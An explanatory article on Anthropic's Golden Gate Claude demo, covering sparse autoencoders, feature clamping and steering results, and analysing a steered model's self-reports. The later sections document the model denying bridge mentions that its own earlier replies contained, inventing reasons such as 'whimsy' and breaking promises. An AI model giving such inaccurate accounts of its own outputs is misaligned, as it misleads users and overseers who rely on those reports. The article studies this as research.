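# Golden Gate Claude: what a language model said about an obsession whose cause was known

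## What did Anthropic change inside Claude, and what did users see?

Golden Gate Claude was a version of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that the AI company Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. For the demonstration they held that pattern at a high value, whatever the user typed, and the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. People shared many of the replies because they were funny. The replies also bear on how far anyone should trust a language model's account of its own behaviour. Usually nobody can check such an account, because nobody knows what caused the behaviour. Here Anthropic caused it deliberately, so readers can compare the model's explanations with what Anthropic did.

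### How a language model writes

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. In a chat, the user's question and the reply so far form a single text, with markers showing whose turn it is.

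On Hard Fork (2024), a New York Times podcast, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson explained some of the demo's odder answers by saying that Claude constantly reads what it has said so far and reacts to it. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and the altered model lists the Golden Gate Bridge among the ingredients. The model then receives that recipe as input and can respond to the oddity just as it could if the user had typed it, without access to its own internals.

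### Activations and the residual stream

In each round, the network computes many intermediate numbers from the text, called activations. Activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the activations are organised. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total, which is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, so the end of a sentence can depend on its beginning. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

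Each layer adds to the stream, so anything that enters at the middle layer stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Altering the stream there doesn't change what the earlier layers compute in that round. It can affect them only if the model writes something different, because the new words become input in the next round.

### From flashing lights to features

A researcher can learn very little by looking at the activations directly. Batson compared them to a box of thousands of flashing green lights. Each concept is spread over many of the network's units (its "neurons"), and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Asking what one neuron means is therefore like asking what the letter C means in English, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one idea.

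Researchers replaced this hope with the working hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Such a direction is called a feature, and it tends to be active when the concept is present in the text. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so a model can hold many more features than its vectors have numbers.

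To find the directions, Anthropic's team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features out of millions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, set out the method and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers, rescaled so that its average squared length is $D$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

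$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i\right)$$

Training sets the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the offset $a_i$ for each feature. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation called ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from those activity levels:

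$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and each feature has one fixed decoder vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described the formula as multiplying the amount each feature fires by that feature's vector, then adding up the results and a constant.

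Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1 \|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2 \|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F \|\mathbf{d}_F\|\right)$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which encourages the SAE to use few active features, and $\lambda$ (set to 5) sets the strength of that penalty. The second term includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector long.

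The loss has no term for bridges or any other concept, so the researchers learn what a feature stands for after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, or "dictionaries", on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. They chose this location partly because the stream takes less compute to work with than the alternatives and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million working ones.

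One of the working features is labelled 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of roughly 34 million. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. According to Batson, it also activates on a description of crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. The next section covers how well this evidence establishes the feature as the cause of the demo's behaviour.

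### Clamping, step by step

Changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs is called steering. Clamping is the kind of steering that holds one feature at a fixed value, whatever the text would have made it. In the appendix on their methods, Templeton and colleagues give a procedure that comes down to four steps at each token:

1. Take the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ at the middle layer and run it through the SAE to get the reconstruction, $\text{SAE}(\mathbf{x})$.
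2. Subtract the reconstruction from the original to get the part the SAE missed: $\text{error}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x})$.
3. Compute the reconstruction again with the chosen feature's activity set to a fixed value $c$, leaving all other features as they were.
4. Add the error back, and pass the sum on to the next layer in place of $\mathbf{x}$.

All the untouched features cancel out of the algebra, so the new vector is simply

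$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

The method would work badly without the error term. If the researchers passed on only the reconstruction, they would lose everything the SAE had failed to capture, and the model would get worse in ways unrelated to bridges. With the error restored, the edit changes the residual stream only along the bridge direction.

An example with made-up numbers shows the steps. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the dictionary has two features, "bridge" with decoder vector (1, 0, 0) and "food" with decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same vectors, with offsets of −0.3 for bridge and −0.24 for food, and the decoder's constant is zero. The model is partway through a recipe, and the stream at the current token is (0.2, 1.5, 2.3).

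The encoder gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for bridge, which ReLU turns into 0. For food it gives 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.3 − 0.24 = 2.5. The reconstruction is therefore 2.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.5, 2.0), and the error is (0.2, 0, 0.3). Suppose the highest observed activity of the bridge feature is 0.5, and we clamp it to ten times that, so $c = 5$. The edited reconstruction is (5, 1.5, 2.0), and adding the error back gives (5.2, 1.5, 2.3). The food content is unchanged, but the bridge signal is now far stronger than any real text would produce.

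At another token, where the text mentions the bridge, the stream might be (0.7, 0.3, 0). The bridge feature is then active at 0.4 before the edit. Clamping sets it to 5 at both tokens, so here the edit adds only 4.6.

In a later post, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic described steering more loosely, as adding a constant in the feature's direction, and referred readers to the original paper for the precise method. Adding a constant is equivalent to clamping wherever the feature would have been off, which for this feature means nearly all ordinary text. But the two methods can give different results in practice. In a November 2025 post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dlouapre reproduced the demo with the Eiffel Tower and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping got the tower into more answers than adding a fixed vector did, without making the answers less fluent. An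 earlier benchmark on Google's Gemma models had found the opposite, so the advantage may depend on the model or the concept.

The researchers applied the edit to every input at every token position, including those in the user's question. When someone asked Golden Gate Claude about pretzels, the model's upper layers carried a strong bridge signal at each word of the question, before it had written anything. Anthropic later listed this as a weakness of its method, because it makes the edit's effect on how the model processes a question hard to separate from its effect on how the model answers.

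Researchers choose the clamp value by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the feature's highest activity over the SAE's training data, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. They guess that this is because a concept in normal text activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tends to break down and may repeat a single token forever. The paper's bridge example uses ten times the maximum. Anthropic did not give the demo's clamp value in its announcement.

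That setting must have taken some care to find. In dlouapre's experiments, weak steering had no visible effect, strong steering produced strings like "E E E E", and the usable range between them was narrow and varied from prompt to prompt. The best value was about twice the feature's observed maximum, and dlouapre could not explain how Anthropic went so much higher without ruining the output. The reason may be model size or a lucky choice of feature. Strong steering can also impair Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, the model's scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell sharply outside a range of −5 to 5. If the bridge feature behaves like those 29, clamping it at ten would somewhat impair the model's general abilities, in addition to making it preoccupied with the bridge.

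### Why this differs from an instruction or from retraining

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), which announced the demo, stressed that the company had used neither of two more familiar ways to get a chatbot to talk about a bridge. One is a system prompt, text the model receives before the conversation, which could tell it to mention the bridge in every answer. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples about the bridge. The demo used the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, and no hidden text told the model to play a part.

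Batson compared the change to electrically stimulating a muscle. Making someone's arm twitch with a small shock is different from asking them to move it, even if the movement looks the same.

How to interpret the model's explanations depends on where the cause of its behaviour is. A system prompt is part of the text, so a model can in principle read it, quote it, and correctly name it as the cause. Fine-tuning leaves no trace in the text, but it changes the weights, which can affect everything the model does, including how it describes itself. Clamping changes neither the text the model is given nor its weights. Nothing Golden Gate Claude could read mentioned a clamp, and its training had finished before the clamp was applied, so it could have reported the real cause only by detecting something about its own activations.

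The outputs differ as well, at least in small models. dlouapre compared the steered Llama with an unsteered copy whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Another language model graded both from 0 to 2 on mentioning the tower, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The prompted model scored 1.67 and the steered one 0.44 on the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The prompted model did the task cleanly, though its mentions of the tower seemed perfunctory, while the steered one repeated itself and wrote awkward sentences. Later adjustments, including clamping, improved the steered model's results but didn't close the gap.

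### Twenty-four hours in May

Anthropic opened the demo on 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out. Visitors to claude.ai, the company's chat site, could click a bridge logo to talk to the altered model. Anthropic warned them that it might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

In one of Anthropic's own examples, the model was asked how to spend ten dollars and recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. In another, it was asked for a love story and wrote about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model justified by the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". He also got a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that started to go wrong around the chocolate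 step. It told him to wipe away any fog and pour the mixture over a "bridge/brick combination", and added that "the bridge will remain accessible for pedestrians to walk along it".

Other cases came up on Hard Fork. Asked for code to load a file, Golden Gate Claude wrote a program that opened goldengatebridge.txt. Its ingredient list for spaghetti and meatballs started with a pound of ground beef and three cups of breadcrumbs, but by the end also included the bridge itself, "for incredible views", and a mile of Pacific beach for a walk after dinner.

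In all of these examples, the answer still takes the form the task calls for. The pelican answer lists names with reasons, the recipes have quantities and steps, and the code opens a file. The bridge tends to appear where the task leaves the content open, such as in a name, a filename or an extra ingredient. This fits Batson's description of the answers as a mixture of ordinary Claude and extra "bridgeness", with the feature set high enough that the bridge kept recurring but low enough that the model did not simply repeat the word "bridge".

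The model also brought up things associated with the bridge, including fog, the beach, and cioppino, a San Francisco fish stew that it named as its favourite food. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, took this as a sign of how concepts cluster inside the model, and Templeton and colleagues did find features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, close to the bridge feature. But once the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are in the text, fog and San Francisco become likely continuations for any language model, steered or not. The transcripts alone therefore cannot show whether these details came directly from the steering or from the words already written. The same problem is more serious when the model comments on its own behaviour.

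When users asked the model about itself, it tended to answer that it was the bridge. Nobody seems to have counted how often it said this, or how often the bridge came up at all. Anthropic wrote of "most queries" in its announcement and of "almost any query" in its plain-language summary of the paper. The replies that spread online were the ones people found worth sharing, so they give a good idea of the kinds of thing the model wrote but not of how often it wrote them. Willison noticed that the model was no longer available about 24 hours after its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to question it since, so the only evidence of what it said is the company's examples and whatever users happened to save.

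## How well is the cause known?

Some parts of the cause of Golden Gate Claude's behaviour are known much better than others. It is certain for practical purposes that Anthropic made the change it described, and there is good evidence that the feature it raised stands for the bridge. How raising that feature led to particular words is largely unknown.

### Did Anthropic make the change?

Users could see that the model had changed. Simon Willison wrote on 24 May that the bridge was likely to come up whatever the question. But nobody outside Anthropic could look inside the model, and a hidden system prompt could also have made it keep mentioning the bridge. The claim that Anthropic changed the model's activations therefore rests on the company's word. There is little reason to doubt it, because Anthropic had already published the method in detail, and outside researchers have since used it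 on open models, which anyone can download and inspect.

The strength of the clamp is less certain. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, like the announcement, gives no figure and describes the feature only as "amplified", and no published setting for the demo is known. Ten times the feature's maximum, which Templeton and colleagues used in their example, is a reasonable guess because the model in that example also began to identify itself as the bridge.

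### What makes the bridge feature active?

Before saying what a feature stands for, Templeton and colleagues wanted to establish that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a matching way.

To measure specificity, the researchers took roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, to score each one from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that clearly matched the description. The strongest activations all scored as highly consistent with "Golden Gate Bridge", and scores fell as the activations got weaker. Using one Claude model to grade the features of another is a shortcut, but the researchers checked a number of the scores by hand, and it isn't hard to tell whether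 a passage mentions a famous bridge.

A more serious worry is that a feature labelled as a concept may track a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several such cases when they repeated Anthropic's work using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs. One feature, automatically labelled "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they pushed it strongly downwards, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, whose label was about Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals".

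The bridge feature passes this test. Templeton and colleagues fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed, and this feature had the highest average activity in every example. It was again the top feature for a picture of the bridge, after the researchers filtered out features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. A feature for the letters "Golden Gate" would not be active on a Russian or Greek sentence, or on a photograph.

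This evidence has some gaps. The researchers could not measure how reliably the feature is active when the bridge comes up (its sensitivity), because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept. This matters little for the demo, where the clamp set the feature's value regardless of the text. A more important gap is that the SAE's training data contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, so most of what we know about the feature comes from other kinds of text.

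Other features also represent the bridge in the model. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the other most active features include one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The clamp raised only the Golden Gate Bridge feature. "The bridge feature" is a fair name for it, but the model's whole concept of the bridge is probably wider.

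### What happens when researchers raise a feature?

Anthropic has described its steering experiments as a way to verify its interpretations of features. This would be circular if the demo's behaviour were the evidence for what the feature means and that meaning were then used to explain the behaviour. The researchers largely avoided this problem because they first interpreted the feature from texts in which it was active, and then raised it in conversations where it would normally have been off, which tested a prediction that could have failed.

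On other models, such predictions often fail. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for controlling two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of four layers, two in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from automatic labels on public SAE features. For each concept they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths, choosing the best strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. The maximum score was 2, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, which later borrowed this scoring scheme. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, against 0.894 for a prompt that asked for the concept. Clamping, Anthropic's method, scored lower still, at 0.088.

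Wu and colleagues attributed part of this to poor labels. They also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. So a feature can be good for detecting a concept in a text and still be poor for getting that concept into an answer. The 1,000 scored activations for the bridge feature therefore could not have predicted the demo by themselves, and the steering results are separate evidence.

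More recent work has had better results with SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features of the larger Gemma model by comparing their activity with the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best 50 matches, clamped those features and tuned the strength for each one. On several forums the steered model scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, although prompting still did better. Their procedure included a filter for features likely to affect the output, but the results were only modestly worse without it. To their surprise, most of the features they had chosen for what activates them also produced the topic on the label.

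The two studies probably disagree because they chose their features differently. Wu and colleagues sampled from a long list of automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and dropped rare topics. The bridge feature was also well chosen, since Templeton and colleagues picked it from millions as an example with a straightforward interpretation. We can therefore infer little about features in general from its success, and the low AxBench average is only weak evidence against it.

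The Eiffel Tower reproduction showed that even a well-chosen feature can be awkward to use. It raised a single feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The feature's highest recorded activity was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when the user asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Steering eight tower features at once, spread over four layers, worked barely better than steering one.

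Llama's best setting was about twice the observed maximum, compared with Anthropic's ten times, but the two multiples may not be on the same scale. The effect on later layers probably depends on how large the added vector is relative to the residual stream. In Llama, the best steering vector was about half as long as a typical stream vector at that layer. Templeton and colleagues give no such ratio for the bridge feature, and if its normal maximum is small compared with the stream, ten times that maximum might be no more disruptive than Llama's setting. Larger models may also tolerate clamping better. In AxBench, clamping scored about twice as high on the 9-billion-weight model as on the smaller one, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

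Ronge and colleagues report similar trouble with strength. They reproduced the basic effect with a different coffee feature, in a middle layer, which changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a feature for coffee and health gave coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea at 6 and damaged grammar at 8. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. I would not read too much into the soccer answer, because the paper shows one completion for each setting and a small disturbance can change a random choice between words. The broader point is better supported, because they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the model's layers, and three with exactly the same label behaved differently.

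These results are a good reason not to rely on steering as a safety control, but they give less reason to doubt what caused the model's behavior in the demo, because Anthropic chose the feature carefully and used a setting that worked on most of what people typed.

### How did the raised feature lead to the words?

There is much less evidence about what happened between the clamp and the text. Anthropic has not explained which computations in the later layers turned a strong bridge signal into a toll, a filename or an answer in the first person.

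Templeton and colleagues had tools for this kind of question. In ablation, they set a feature to zero at one token and measured how much the prediction of the next word changed. Attribution estimates the same effect with less computation. They used both on the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completes with "Sacramento". The features that mattered most were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team. That looks like a chain of reasoning, although they call the example somewhat cherry-picked. They do not report a similar analysis of the steered bridge answers.

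In the same experiments, a feature's activity was a poor guide to its influence on the answer. The Lakers feature was among the five most important for the answer, yet it ranked only 70th by activity across the prompt. Over the two prompts that the researchers studied fully, a feature's activity had a correlation of about 0.12 with its effect when ablated, compared with about 0.81 for attribution. So although the bridge feature was certainly very active at every token of every conversation in the demo, it was not necessarily the main influence on each word.

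Overlap between related features, such as those for the bridge and Alcatraz, also complicates the question of cause. Suppose the bridge and Alcatraz vectors both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3 (an invented figure). Moving the stream 5 units along the bridge vector then also moves it 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units along the Alcatraz vector, and later layers may treat this as a sign of Alcatraz. A mention of the island could therefore come directly from this overlap or from an earlier mention of the bridge in the text.

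On an open model, researchers could begin to separate these routes by feeding the steered model's answer to the unsteered model and measuring how likely each word is given the words before it. If "fog" is already likely without the clamp, the earlier text is enough to explain it. The Eiffel Tower experiment included a similar measure, but it was averaged over each answer and used to help tune the steering strength. Outsiders cannot run this test on Golden Gate Claude.

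### Which statements can an outsider check?

An outside observer can treat the clamp as the known cause of the obsession, so any explanation from the model that cites an instruction or special training on bridges is wrong. A report that something is pushing its answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge is correct, at least about the push and the topic. The published evidence doesn't show whether "the bridge", "the bridge and its surroundings" or "San Francisco landmarks" best describes what the clamp added at such an extreme value. There is also no published setting against which to check the model's remarks about how strong the push was.

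The observer also knows the right comparison, which is ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet answering the same question with the same settings. Only the clamp differs between the two, so if the altered model mentions the bridge far more often over many questions, the clamp is responsible, whatever the internal mechanism. This reasoning is weaker for a single answer. Either model will probably mention the bridge when a user asks what to see in San Francisco, but a bridge in a spaghetti recipe is almost certainly due to the clamp.

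There is no such standard for the choice of a particular word. If Golden Gate Claude explains that it put fog in a love story to create atmosphere, an observer can say that the clamp made a story about the bridge much more likely, but not whether atmosphere had anything to do with the fog.

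## What did the model say about its own behaviour, and how much of it was true?

Much of what Golden Gate Claude wrote about itself was false, including some of its statements about its own earlier replies, which it could read. The surviving evidence is one example from Anthropic's researchers, a long conversation that a user saved, and fragments that other people posted at the time. All of it is self-report, meaning the model's own statements about what it had said, why it had said it, what state it was in, and what it would do next.

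### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

The best-known self-report comes from the research that preceded the public demo. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and asked the model, "what is your physical form?" The ordinary model usually answered that it had none and was an AI model. The clamped model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and added that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself". Anthropic quoted the exchange in its plain-language summary.

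This is obviously false even to someone who doesn't know about the clamp, but the clamp probably explains the error. The model was generating a description of itself while its later layers carried a very strong bridge signal, and the bridge ended up in the description. The steering affected the answer, but the model didn't report being steered. An accurate report would have been closer to "I am an AI model, and something is pushing my answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge".

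The example has an advantage over the demo conversations because Anthropic also gave the unaltered model's usual answer to the same question. But it is only one question. Anthropic printed the clamped answer with cuts and did not say how often the researchers had asked the question.

Anthropic said in its announcement of the demo that if a user asked the model what it imagined it looked like, it would probably answer that it imagined it looked like the bridge. This milder answer is harder to call false, since the question invites the model to make something up.

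The same effect appeared in a Llama model that dlouapre had steered towards the Eiffel Tower. When the blog AI Weirdness asked it the question about physical form, it described a "tower-like shape" about 50 metres high. This was wrong about the model and also about the tower, which is about 330 metres high. Still in the manner of a helpful assistant, the model then said it wasn't there to share its own design and offered to help the user instead.

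### One conversation from start to finish

The public demo did not always claim to be the bridge. On 24 May 2024 Issa Rice, under the account name riceissa (2024), posted a conversation titled *golden gate claude, round 1*, in which the model gives fifteen replies and never says that it is the bridge.

In its first reply, the model welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and described a fine spring day with people out walking and taking photos. Rice then asked who it was. The model correctly answered that it was Claude, an AI from Anthropic with no physical form. It also called itself "particularly fascinated" by the bridge.

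Rice then asked the model why it was obsessed with the bridge. The model answered that it had no "particular obsession or fixation", and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks in a helpful and engaging way.

Rice asked the model why it kept mentioning the bridge. The model's reply opened with "You're absolutely right", but then denied that it kept mentioning the bridge and called the impression that it did an illusion. It said its first response had not mentioned the bridge at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge", which is a contradiction. The first response names the bridge in its second sentence. The model also said that when Rice asked who it was, it had "decided to be whimsical" and pretended to be in San Francisco. But its reply to that question says that it lives "in the cloud as computer code", and the reply that pretends to be at the bridge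 is the one before it. The model then said it had no control over which part of "the images" represented San Francisco, and in the next sentence offered to stop mentioning the bridge.

Rice turned the offer into a game in which the model was not to mention San Francisco or the bridge for the next ten responses. The model used the words "the iconic San Francisco bridge" when it accepted. That may be a fair way of repeating the rules, so the first real test came when Rice asked how it was doing. The model said it was doing great, although it had been "a bit concerned" about the low fog that morning, and mentioned the winds blowing through the bay area. This was the only one of the fifteen replies that didn't refer to the bridge.

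Rice asked again who it was. The model gave its name and maker, denied having a physical form, and claimed that it could recreate San Francisco's landmarks through its "software and sensors". It then said it would try to say this without mentioning "the massive bridge". When Rice pointed out that it had lost, it agreed that it "couldn't resist" mentioning the city. It then promised to stop trying to avoid the subject and to be more obedient. These promises are hard to reconcile, because the game required it to avoid the subject.

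The model promised to be "extra careful" in a second round. Rice asked where it was located. It replied that it couldn't say, because that would involve discussing the iconic bridge, and it offered an orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. Rice asked why it had mentioned San Francisco. It answered that it hadn't done so in this round, although the last sentence of its previous reply contained the city's name. When Rice declared the round lost, the model agreed once more, said that avoiding the bridge was "harder than I expected", and promised to mention neither the bridge nor the city next time.

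The third round lasted one reply. The model placed itself on the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. When Rice pointed this out, the model answered that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge, a sight that "demands attention". It said that since it couldn't avoid the subject, it might as well embrace it.

### How the statements compare with the facts

The four kinds of statement need different evidence. The transcript alone shows what the model had said earlier, and its later replies show whether it kept its promises. A claim about why it mentioned the bridge has to be compared with what Anthropic did to the model. Claims about its state are the hardest to judge, because some of them may be about feelings.

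| What the model stated | Kind | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| It is the Golden Gate Bridge (Anthropic's example) | State | False |
| Its first reply did not mention the bridge | What it had said | False |
| It had not mentioned San Francisco in the second round | What it had said | False |
| It had mentioned San Francisco, as Rice objected | What it had said | True |
| It brought up the bridge out of whimsy | Why | False |
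| It has no obsession with the bridge | State | False of its behaviour; unknown of any feeling |
| It would mention neither bridge nor city in the third round | What it would do | False |
| It cannot resist mentioning the bridge | State | Nearly true, but names no cause |

The model's false statements about its own words are the most surprising, because it needed no knowledge of its activations to describe those words correctly. The greeting that names the bridge was part of its input when it denied having mentioned the bridge. In the second round, the sentence about San Francisco was likewise part of its input. When the model did describe its earlier words correctly, it was agreeing with something Rice had just pointed out.

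The model's ignorance of the clamp may not be the only reason its explanations were false, because it also misdescribed text that was in its context window. Giving such a model better access to its own activations might not have been enough to make its account accurate.

The model attributed its behaviour to its job of describing landmarks, the bridge's place as an image of San Francisco, a whimsical decision and, at the end, the beauty of the sight. It did not mention an experiment or a change to itself in any of these explanations. Ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet had the same training and knowledge of the bridge's fame, and was just as free to be whimsical, but it did not bring the bridge into most of its answers. This counts against all four explanations as the cause of the obsession. The transcript alone is enough to reject whimsy, because the reply that the model called a pretence contains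 no pretence.

Psychologists call a false explanation of one's own behaviour confabulation when the person doesn't mean to deceive, and the word fits here. Deception seems unlikely, because Rice could refute the model's denial by scrolling up. We can't tell from one transcript why a steered model produces such explanations.

The model's claim that it had no control over the images comes closest to the truth. It did lack control over something, and a generous reader might take the remark as a slight awareness of the clamp. But the conversation contained no images, and the model offered to stop in the next sentence. The model made so many statements about itself that a few phrases were likely to fit the facts by chance.

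### Fascination and obsession

"Particularly fascinated" is a more interesting case because the model used the phrase before Rice had mentioned an obsession. It accurately describes the model's behaviour. But the clamp pushed the bridge into whatever the model wrote, including what it wrote about itself. It could therefore have produced both the false statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and the roughly accurate "I'm particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge" without the model detecting anything about its own state. One question later, the model denied having any fixation.

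That denial is false if "obsessed" means returning to one topic whatever the question, because the model did that. No published evidence settles whether it was obsessed in the sense of having a feeling or a craving. Its remarks about worrying over the morning fog are easier to judge, since it had no mornings and could not see the weather.

The model wrote that "as an artificial intelligence" it had no obsession, a formula chatbots often use when people ask about their inner lives. A later experiment gives a reason to put little weight on it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) applied negative steering to the open model OLMo-2-32B and gave it a tool that removed the steering. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns at full steering strength and about 21% at half strength. On one of the turns when it used the tool, it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences and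 so could not say how things were going for it. Using the tool doesn't prove that OLMo felt anything, but it does show that a model can act on a change to its activations while writing a stock sentence that gives no hint of the change. The researchers say they measured behaviour because training easily shapes such self-reports.

Replies that users posted to a public forum during the Golden Gate demo also suggest that the formula had little to do with the model's condition. When someone asked for its favourite Aesop's fable, the model denied having a real favourite, gave some information about the fables, and described the bridge. When someone asked for its favourite Bible verse, it again denied having one, this time saying that it was an artificial intelligence, and did not mention the bridge. The model therefore gave much the same denial whether or not it displayed the obsession. It also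 brought up the bridge after a stock refusal. When someone asked how to hotwire a car, it declined, saying that would be illegal, and then offered photos of the bridge.

### Promises, and the one remark that was nearly right

In Rice's transcript, the model promised several times to avoid the bridge. Some of these promises, such as to "do my best", are too vague to check, because nobody can measure how hard the model tried. The promise before the third round was definite, and the model broke it in its next reply. By then Rice had watched the model lose twice and could have predicted its behaviour better than the model did.

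Another user posted a similar reply about Apple, in which the model wrote that it had got "turned around" and would now give the real facts about the company. It then stated that Apple was founded in 1937, the year the bridge opened, and had originally made products like the Golden Gate Bridge. Its admission of confusion was fair, but it did not give the real facts it had promised.

The model's most accurate statement about the obsession came after the third failure, when it said it could not resist mentioning the bridge. The clamp did make the subject very hard to avoid. When one user asked for activities that did not involve the bridge, the model suggested walking or biking across it. The model's claim that it could not resist is slightly too strong, because it left the bridge out when Rice asked how it was doing and when someone else asked about the Bible. But the claim is much more accurate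 than the earlier one that the repeated mentions were an illusion.

The model gives no cause in this remark, though, except that the bridge is an amazing sight. It could also easily have made the remark without any inside knowledge, since the text it was reading already included three lost rounds. Introspection, in the strict sense, is a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes. The remark and the other accurate statements in the conversation may have been introspective, but nothing in the transcript requires that explanation. The model could have learned its name and maker in training, and the rest of the information was already in the conversation.

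Many of the surviving replies don't comment on the bridge appearing where it didn't belong. In the pretzel recipe that Willison (2024) published in full, the model introduced "a great recipe", listed a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater among the ingredients, and gave seven steps without remarking on anything odd. Calling the recipe "great" was a small, incorrect self-report. Someone who relied only on the model's comments about its work would not have learned of the problem.

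### How far the transcripts can be trusted

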